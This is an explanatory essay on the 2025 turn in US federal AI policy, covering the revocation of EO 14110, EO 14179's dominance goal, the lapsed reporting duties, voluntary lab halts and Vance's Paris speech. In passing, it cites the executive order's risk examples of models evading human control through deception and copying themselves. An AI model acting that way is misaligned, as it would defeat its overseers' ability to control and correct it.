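# The 2025 turn in US federal AI policy from safety toward AI dominance, and how it treats a lab's voluntary halt

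## Federal AI policy before 2025, and what a voluntary halt is

US federal policy on artificial intelligence changed direction in January 2025. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the main AI safety order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (notes to *15 U.S.C. § 9401*). His administration later renamed the federal office that tests AI models and opposed state AI laws. In 2026, some of the companies that build the most capable models (usually called labs, or frontier labs) stopped training or held back a model because they judged it unsafe to continue, though no law required them to. A government that sees AI as a race has reason to treat such a decision as a setback, and it has legal powers over these companies.

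Trump replaced a set of presidential instructions and company promises, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Congress had passed very little legislation to back them.

### Orders, rules and promises

An executive order (EO) is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress's research service, that the Constitution never mentions such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, though everyone accepts that he can. An order has the force of law only when it draws on a power the president already has from the Constitution or a statute. To make a private company do something, a president therefore needs a power that applies to that company.

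Executive orders stay in force after a president leaves, until a court strikes them down or someone changes them. The next president can change them immediately with a new order, without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by the first President Bush that required federal contractors to post a notice telling employees they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked that order in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

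Congress can end this back and forth by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia. It did not do this for Biden's AI order. Regulations fall between orders and statutes in how hard they are to reverse. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments, and undoing one normally means repeating that procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, written when Trump was about to succeed Obama, relays a similar point from Congress's researchers, that how easily a new president can reverse a policy depends on whether his predecessor made it by order, policy statement or rule.

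A voluntary commitment is weaker than any of these. In July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to Washington (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce promises that his staff had negotiated. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks with governments and each other, and guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. They did not promise to stop if a test went badly. The promises were also temporary, lasting "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the announcement as quoted in Mondaq's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*.

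The commitments may be enforceable even though they are called voluntary. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that broke one, because the commission judges public statements by how an ordinary consumer would understand them. The paper concedes that this is no substitute for legislation.

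### What Executive Order 14110 contained

Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers workers, civil rights, privacy, health care, hiring and foreign policy. The first of its eight principles requires AI to be safe and secure, which includes testing systems "before they are put to use". Section 4 contains most of the provisions on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

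That section relies on a defined term, "dual-use foundation model". The term means a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Biden gave three examples of such a risk: making it much easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

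Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies that were developing such models, or showing an intent to, to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, with the physical and digital protections around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

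Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. As worded, the duty did not require them to run these tests, so a company that had skipped one had no results to hand over.

Commerce was to define which models the duty covered. Until then, Biden applied it to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, and the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data center. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little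 under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a real training run would take longer.

The order's authority over the companies came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains, the law lets the president shape domestic industry so that companies can supply the materials and goods that national defense needs. That is an odd foundation for a safety rule, and the order's wording reflects it, since the stated aim of the reporting duty was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A president more interested in availability than in safety could use the same statute.

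Commerce later tried to write the duty into a regulation. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required companies to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

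Biden used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

The technical work went largely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. It had 270 days to write a supplement on generative AI to its existing AI Risk Management Framework, extend its advice on secure software to cover AI models, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and produce guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. NIST's guidelines are not binding by themselves,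 but companies adopt them and regulators sometimes refer to them.

Section 10 dealt with the government's own use of AI, where Biden was instructing officials who worked for him. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, had 150 days to issue guidance under which each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. These included checking the quality of the data, testing for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use, and letting a human reconsider decisions that went against them. Biden discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. The section did not apply to national security systems, which he left to a separate memorandum.

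EO 14110 created no license for AI models. A lab did not need federal approval to start a training run, finish it or release the resulting model, and the order gave no official the power to stop a run. A company that reported an alarming test result to the Commerce Department had done what section 4.2 required and could decide for itself what to do next. Outsiders could not use the order to compel action in court either, because its closing section includes the usual disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

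### The AI Safety Institute

Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the same week that Biden signed the order, while Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. Commerce placed the institute inside NIST to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them, and work with similar bodies abroad, starting with Britain's (U.S. Department of Commerce, *At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped design the order as a White House aide, became the institute's director. By the order's first anniversary, Commerce counted about 280 members in an AI safety consortium it had set up alongside the institute.

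The institute had no power to demand access to models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks with the company and, together with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that such memoranda are not legally binding. OpenAI could therefore release a model even if the institute had raised concerns about it.

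The Commerce Department had created the institute by announcement, without legislation from Congress. A later Commerce secretary could therefore rename it and change its priorities the same way, as one did in June 2025.

### What counts as a voluntary halt

No official could stop a model, so any halt was left to the labs. A voluntary halt is a lab's decision to stop training, using or releasing a model for a safety reason when no law requires it to. Delaying a launch because the product is unfinished does not count, nor does withdrawing a model under a court order. Some cases are borderline, such as when a lab holds a model back after officials have indicated that they would prefer it to.

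A lab can pause training, the kind of halt that keeps a model from becoming more capable. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and labs save copies of the model along the way, so a paused run can usually resume where it stopped. The lab loses time, and it also loses money on idle chips unless it finds other work for them.

Withholding a release affects the technology much less. The model exists, the lab's staff may keep using it, and work on its successor can continue. Customers can't use the model, and the lab loses the revenue it would have brought in. Outsiders may think the company has fallen behind when it is only withholding its best product.

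Restricting internal use is the hardest of these to see from outside. Labs use their newest models for their own coding and experiments long before the public gets them, so a lab that restricts this slows its own research. It also limits what a misbehaving model can do inside the company. OpenAI did all of these things in 2026.

A lab that halts alone bears all the losses, since its rivals carry on. Labs can share the losses by agreeing to halt together, or to a coordinated slowdown in which all of them develop frontier models more slowly. But competition law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output. Biden's order offered no exemption and listed "stopping unlawful collusion" among its aims for the AI market. Labs that want to slow down together may therefore need an antitrust waiver, a legal assurance that the government will not treat their agreement as a cartel.

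The length of a halt also matters. A lab can fit a pause of a few days into its ordinary schedule. A pause that lasts until better safeguards exist has no end date, and outsiders have little way to check how close the lab is to meeting that condition. A government worried about losing a race would probably find the open-ended pause more troubling.

No federal rule before 2025 required a halt or forbade one. A company above the reporting threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about its "ongoing or planned" training, so the department would presumably have learned that a run had stopped. The company did not have to report a withheld release as such, though it might have listed it among the measures it had taken to meet safety objectives.

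The labs had meanwhile promised to stop under certain conditions. These promises appear in their safety frameworks, the published documents that state which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of that December ruled out further development of any model that still rated "critical" for risk after safeguards. In both cases, the lab ran the tests and judged the results, and no outsider could hold it to its pledge. Anthropic loosened its pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its commitment to pause whenever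 it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer stop if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

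## What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended and what it left

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled EO 14110 on Trump's first day back in office, along with a long list of other Biden orders and memoranda. A follow-up order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, puts the total at 78. The AI order is the 59th entry, between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section of Executive Order 14148 justifies the whole list with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gives no reason for cancelling the AI order in particular.

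The revocation ended Biden's instructions immediately, but it didn't undo what agencies had already done under them. A memorandum or regulation stays in place until the responsible agency withdraws it. Trump therefore also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

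### The new policy and the review for obstacles

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January, deals only with AI. Its opening section describes it as revoking existing AI policies that act as barriers to innovation, but none of its later sections revoke anything. Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 three days earlier. The new order added a policy, a deadline for a plan and a second review.

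Section 2 states the policy in a single sentence, which commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for three purposes, "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order takes its definition of artificial intelligence from an existing statute but does not define dominance. Dominance could mean having the most capable models, the largest share of the world market or the most computing power, and advancing one of these can set back another. Selling more chips abroad, for example, raises the American market share but also helps foreign labs catch up. The word "safety" does not appear in the order.

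Section 4 gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this policy, which they published in July 2025.

In Section 5, Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all the "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under EO 14110. They had to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

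The threshold for reviewers is low, since a measure need only be one that "may be" inconsistent with dominance. Trump did not ask them to weigh the harm a measure prevents against its burden on companies. No lab has to follow the red-teaming guidelines that Biden had requested from NIST, so one reviewer could leave them alone. Another could call them an obstacle because customers and courts may come to expect compliance. A defender of the guidelines would have to argue that they help America lead, perhaps because a lab that tests its models is less likely to have an accident that damages the whole industry. An official could make that argument, since national security is one of the policy's stated purposes.

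### What ended and what survived

The revocation called into question measures with different legal foundations, and those differences largely explain what happened to each. The table also includes some measures that belonged to the same body of policy but did not come from EO 14110.

| Measure | Date | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' duty to report large training runs | October 2023 | Ended the same day |
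| Commerce Department's draft reporting rule | September 2024 | Ended in practice, as an unfinished draft |
| OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | March and September 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 by M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Kept |
| National security memorandum on AI | October 2024 | Kept at first, pending a review |
| Chip-export rule | January 2025 | Ended in practice in May 2025 |
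| EO 14141, on infrastructure for AI | January 2025 | Replaced in July 2025 |
| National emergency over cyberattacks | April 2015 | Kept |

The reporting duty was the only part of EO 14110 that bound the labs directly. The Commerce Department used it at least once, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. The draft rule printed in the Federal Register (2024) would have made that survey routine. BIS took comments until 11 October 2024, and the law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, expected a final rule within months, but Trump revoked the order before BIS issued one.

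The revocation ended the reporting duty but left the legal power behind it. BIS cited three authorities for its draft: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order in which President Obama delegated powers under that act to the Commerce Department, and EO 14110. Trump revoked only EO 14110. The act lets a president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so he could revive the reporting duty with a new order for as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

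The revocation also left in place the national emergency behind the powers Biden had used against foreign customers of US cloud companies. Obama had declared that emergency over cyberattacks in 2015. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces the letter of 17 March 2025 in which Trump reported the revocation to Congress and noted that the emergency remained in effect.

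The Office of Management and Budget's memoranda govern how federal agencies use and buy AI, and they are the only documents Trump named for revision in section 5. He gave the office 60 days to revise them, and it issued the two replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late.

The rules for agencies' own use of AI changed less than the two presidents' language suggests. Under M-24-10, Biden's budget office divided risky uses into those affecting people's rights and those affecting their safety. For both, agencies had to assess the impact, test the system before using it, monitor it and train the staff who ran it. For uses affecting rights, they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected groups and notify people of decisions that went against them. M-25-21 merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI. It keeps the impact assessment, testing, monitoring, training, human oversight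 and a way to appeal, and agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Trump's budget office dropped the specific duties on discrimination and on notifying people. The purchasing memoranda, M-24-18 and M-25-22, apply each administration's practices to contracts, and M-25-22 also directs agencies to favor American products.

Revoking EO 14110 did not change NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The framework did not depend on the order, because Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order. Trump could still ask NIST to edit it.

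The national security memorandum of October 2024 covered military and intelligence agencies' use of AI, a subject EO 14110 had left out. Trump did not include the memorandum among the 78 documents he revoked. Instead, he told his national security adviser to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend by early March 2025 which ones to rescind. He did not require the adviser to publish the recommendations, so the January orders don't show whether the memorandum would be kept.

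The chip-export rule imposed much heavier obligations on companies than anything in EO 14110. Biden's officials issued it on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it rested on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which could rise if providers met security standards and accepted strict reporting. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would also have put the first export controls on model weights.

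Companies were due to comply with the Biden rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS sent a final rule on chip exports to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) linked that filing to an official notice that BIS intended to rescind parts of the Biden rule. If that is right, some of the rule's text was still on the books ten months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. The replacement was not obviously lighter. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the withdrawn draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, though an administration official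 called it preliminary.

EO 14141, on infrastructure for AI development, was also not on the January list. Biden had signed it the day before the chip rule came out. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in an order that speeds up permits for data centers (reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*). Both presidents wanted more data centers, which may be why EO 14141 lasted six months longer than the orders on the list.

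### Had the order been a burden?

In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump described EO 14110 as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Some facts support a milder version of the complaint. Hinckley Allen warned that companies that violated the draft reporting rule would risk civil and criminal penalties. The list of questions BIS could ask was open-ended, and a company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS also expected more companies to cross the threshold as the technology advanced. So a lab in 2024 could reasonably worry about what the duty would become, whatever its burden at the time.

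The estimated reporting burden was small. When BIS published the draft, it estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Agencies have an incentive to estimate low, but even at ten times the estimate, the work would occupy about 25 full-time employees across an industry that was spending billions of dollars on chips. Labs also kept releasing models during the fifteen months the order was in force, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

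The inventory mostly supports the view that EO 14110 imposed little on the labs. The order's most detailed obligations fell on federal agencies, and Trump's budget office kept many of them. The chip rule, which would have restricted companies most, was issued under a separate statute and never took effect. These facts are hard to reconcile with the word "paralyze." The revocation may still have mattered, because a report that takes a company eight weeks of work can contain information the government can't get any other way.

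BIS made this case in its draft, partly in terms that a supporter of dominance could accept. It wanted to know how many US companies were building large models, or had the computers to do so, to judge whether the government should "stimulate development" of these models. It also argued that American military suppliers would fall behind foreign competitors without them. By ending the reporting duty, Trump gave up a regular count of the companies his own policy depends on.

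### What a lab no longer has to report

If the draft had become a binding rule and a lab paused a training run above 10^26 operations in late September, its next notification would be due on 15 October. That notification would have to cover large runs from the quarter just ended and any planned for the next six months, so the lab would have to list the run whether or not it meant to resume. BIS would then send questions on the subjects listed in EO 14110, and the lab would have until about mid-November to reply. By then the government would probably know that the run had stopped and why.

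BIS would have learned less as a pause went on. After a full quarter without a large run or a new cluster, and with none planned for the next six months, the lab could have affirmed that it had nothing to report. It would have had to repeat that statement for seven quarters, but without explaining it. The draft also did not separately require a lab to report that it was withholding a finished model. BIS would have learned of that only through its follow-up questions, and only if a recent or planned run or a new cluster obliged the lab to file.

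Since the revocation, no standing federal order has required a lab to notify the Commerce Department when it starts, pauses or abandons a training run. The lab can also keep the results of its dangerous-capability tests private, including any result that made it stop.

The Trump administration has since tried to recover some of this information without compelling anyone to provide it. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models, mainly as a way to override state laws. The commission could begin only after the Commerce Department published a review of those laws, due on 11 March 2026. As of late April the department had not announced the review, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

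On 2 June 2026, after officials were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit software flaws, Trump signed an order on early access to models. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order invites labs to share models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners get them. Trump ruled out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes a process that starts when a developer chooses to submit a model. A lab that has abandoned a training run has no finished model to submit, and a lab that is withholding a finished model can decline to take part.

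The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026 relies on checks inside the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set when the companies met officials on 3 December. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor or a board member would probably hear about a halted run, but none of the milestones announced on 3 December requires the company to tell the government about it.

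## The argument for speed in Vice President Vance's Paris speech

Executive Order 14179 committed the government to AI dominance without explaining why the country should hurry. Vice President JD Vance gave the reasons nineteen days later, on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows that he spoke for about fifteen minutes. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, called the speech brilliant. The administration reused a line from it in the action plan it published that July.

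### The summit and its declaration

The Paris summit was the third in a series of international meetings on AI. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that attended, including China's, signed a declaration that acknowledged AI's risks and promised policies to address them. By Paris the name had changed to the AI Action Summit. Leaders there talked mostly about innovation and left the dangers of frontier models largely to side events, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

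The Paris summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, which more than 60 governments and international bodies joined. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports 61 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories of all kinds. The signatories wanted AI to be open, ethical, safe, trustworthy, environmentally sustainable, and free of market concentration. None of the priorities HRD lists would have limited how a lab trains or releases a model.

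Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that China signed the declaration but the United States and Britain did not. France and India co-hosted the summit. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States gave no immediate explanation, but The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders' declaration* (2025) cited reports that it had objected to the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI".

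The US refusal to sign the declaration is weak evidence of hostility to safety, because safety campaigners disliked the text too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* records a complaint from Max Tegmark, a prominent voice on those risks, that the text ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley about smarter-than-human systems. The blogger thezvi agreed that governments were right to refuse, but claimed that the American delegation had demanded the omissions that safety advocates objected to. If so, the US got the text on risk weakened and then rejected the declaration over its language on inclusion.

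### What Vance promised

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He then made four commitments, which Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces:

- American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide", and the US would be the partner that other countries and businesses choose as they adopt AI.
- The administration would encourage growth, since excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
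- AI would stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" that creates jobs.

He supported these with claims about the harm restriction does, who wants it, what it turns into, and who benefits abroad when free countries slow down. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

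### The cost of delay

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and expected it to transform medicine, national security and the economy. He said that restricting it now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute welcomed this as a defense of permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try a new technology without first getting approval. It contrasted this principle with Europe's precautionary approach, which it blamed for the continent's failure to produce leading technology companies.

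Critics of the speech don't generally deny that AI could bring large benefits. Rob Miles, whom thezvi quotes, would happily see governments build fusion plants and pursue gene editing at full speed, because "most technologies fail in survivable ways". He makes an exception for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, because he thinks its failures might not be survivable. The main disagreement is whether people could recover from the worst AI failure and learn from it. If so, they could fix problems as they appear, as they did with steam boilers. Otherwise, the size of the benefits doesn't settle how fast to go. Vance didn't address that question. He placed AI among things that "could be conceived of as dangerous" and went on to the dangers of holding back.

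Vance's argument also treats a delayed benefit much like a lost one. A lab that stops work for six weeks delays the benefits of its next model by about six weeks. Society loses those benefits for good only if something irreversible happens in the meantime, as it could under a licensing system that lasted for years and discouraged people from starting companies. The argument from benefits is not enough to oppose a short pause without the further claim that rivals will use the time to advance.

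Vance also promised that AI "will never replace human beings". Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who had helped build a team that worked on the subject, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that nobody had a plan to ensure this.

### Who asks for regulation

Vance said that those "most aggressively demanding" that governments regulate AI were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit.

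This argument was already familiar in Silicon Valley. Mollman (2023) reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* that Gurley, a venture capitalist, got his audience at a Los Angeles conference in September 2023 to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" The economic reasoning is sound, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A company needs lawyers, audits and paperwork whether it has 50 or 50,000 employees. A large company spreads that cost over many customers, while a small one may never enter the market. Vance gave the example of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and said some small firms have blocked European users to avoid the expense.

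The argument fits the AI rules of the time less well. According to thezvi, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had opposed all the relevant regulations in public and in private, while support from Anthropic and Elon Musk was lukewarm at best. Outsiders can't easily check what companies say in private, but when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked at the summit about AI regulation in Europe, he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

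Biden's reporting duty doesn't fit the pattern either, since it fell on a few of the biggest developers and spared most startups.

Some of Vance's supporters had Anthropic in mind. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* argues that the company and the wider AI safety movement followed a strategy it attributes to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto firm FTX, of asking Congress for strict regulation and then steering it toward competitors. Bankman-Fried did invest in Anthropic and fund safety groups, but that doesn't establish that they shared his plan, and the article gives no example of a rule that Anthropic sought in order to shut out a rival.

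Brundage shares the worry about industry influence, and says he left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. But he points out that the warnings also come from outside the big companies, including from an international scientific report that seems well protected from industry influence. He adds that some executives kept raising the alarm under the Trump administration, though they had little to gain from it. Vance's own test favors those executives, since a warning that irritates the government is unlikely to be a bid for its favors.

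Vance's concern about concentrated power would be more convincing if the administration acted on it in other ways. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* recalls that he once called for breaking up Google and admired Lina Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair known for aggressive enforcement against large companies. Khan's successor was retreating from her policies, and the declaration the US refused to sign included a warning against market concentration. Vance has at least kept raising the concern in public. Undated headlines in Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates* report him calling a "hyper-monopolist" the biggest AI risk and supporting antitrust action.

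Even when a company would profit from a rule, its motive doesn't show whether the danger is real. A tobacco company and a public health agency could both support a ban on flavored cigarettes, for different reasons. Officials who suspect a lab's motives have good reason to test its models themselves. That requires technical staff and access to the models, which the government had in February 2025 only through the AI Safety Institute and its voluntary agreements.

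### Safety rules and censorship

Vance used two cases to argue that controls on technology can become controls on opinion. The first was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which he criticized for making companies take down content and police misinformation. He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but said it was "something quite different" to keep adults from reading opinions that officials consider false. The second came from the United States, where AI image generators had depicted George Washington as black and soldiers of the First World War as women.

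The argument is persuasive against rules on what a model may say about politics or history, but much less so against the red-team reporting in Executive Order 14110, which concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that might copy themselves. A government can require a company to report whether its model helps people make a pathogen without taking a position on any political question. Vance didn't distinguish between these two kinds of rule in Paris.

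The image generators also raise a problem for Vance's case against government interference. Companies had made those design choices themselves, yet he promised that the administration "will ensure" that AI systems developed in America are free from ideological bias. He evidently thought that a company's choices about its own models were still the government's concern, even if the company was free from regulation.

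### The race with China

Without naming China, Vance spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" that use AI to rewrite history and watch their citizens, and of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. He warned other countries against such regimes' cheap, subsidized technology, from security cameras to 5G equipment. His supporters were more direct. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, listed the Chinese Communist Party among Vance's three audiences, along with the European Union and Big Tech. The R Street Institute argued that if regulation crippled Western companies, autocratic governments would take their place.

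Vance's argument for speed rests on the race premise, the claim that AI is a contest between nations, chiefly the US and China, in which a country that falls behind can't catch up. That is true only if China wants roughly what the US wants, China is close enough to overtake the US, and a lost lead is hard to regain. Vance said that America led and that its rivals were dangerous, but he didn't argue for any of these three conditions.

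When Vance spoke, people already disagreed about how far the United States was ahead of China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model in January 2025, and R Street considered the release a wake-up call. thezvi thought that people had panicked. He thought DeepSeek had done impressive work but had not fully caught up with the leading American labs, and that its lack of good chips would make its position increasingly difficult. In the autumn of 2026 the most capable models were still American, while Chinese companies made many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

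A pause shortens a lab's lead by no more than the length of the pause, as long as the rival keeps its usual pace. If the rival were six months behind, a two-week halt to all progress at the leading lab would use up about a thirteenth of the lead. In practice the loss could be smaller, because researchers can work on other things while a run is paused and followers learn partly from the models that leaders release. It could be larger if the paused model would have sped up the lab's research. An open-ended halt could use up the whole lead.

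Countries compete for customers as well as capability. A foreign company that builds its products on a free Chinese model may keep using Chinese models even if better American ones exist. The Los Angeles Times reports that China says open-source AI benefits everyone, while critics see it as a way to spread Beijing's influence. If the critics are right, an American lab that withholds a model loses some customers to Chinese alternatives, even if the United States keeps its technical lead. That loss matters to the administration because it has committed to being the partner of choice.

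It is harder to establish what China is racing for. In the same report, the Associated Press described China's state-backed companies as vying for dominance, but also said that Beijing wanted control at home and a part in writing global rules. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing presented that position in Paris, and China signed the declaration. Its signature is little evidence of what Chinese labs intend, since the declaration imposed no limits on them. R Street wrote that China was developing AI with "very different goals in mind", meaning repression rather than freedom.

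In an April 2026 discussion published by Kuo (2026) in *The China Debate We're Not Having*, Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs at Johns Hopkins, said that ideas he had met in science fiction had become cornerstones of the US debate. He named the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence accelerates beyond human control or understanding, and AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Farrell was talking about Americans, so his remark doesn't show what China's leaders believe. If they mainly want AI in factories and public administration, the race has no single finish line, and a few weeks' lead in the most advanced model matters less than the race premise implies. If they want AGI too, or would want it once an American lab came close, the premise is much stronger.

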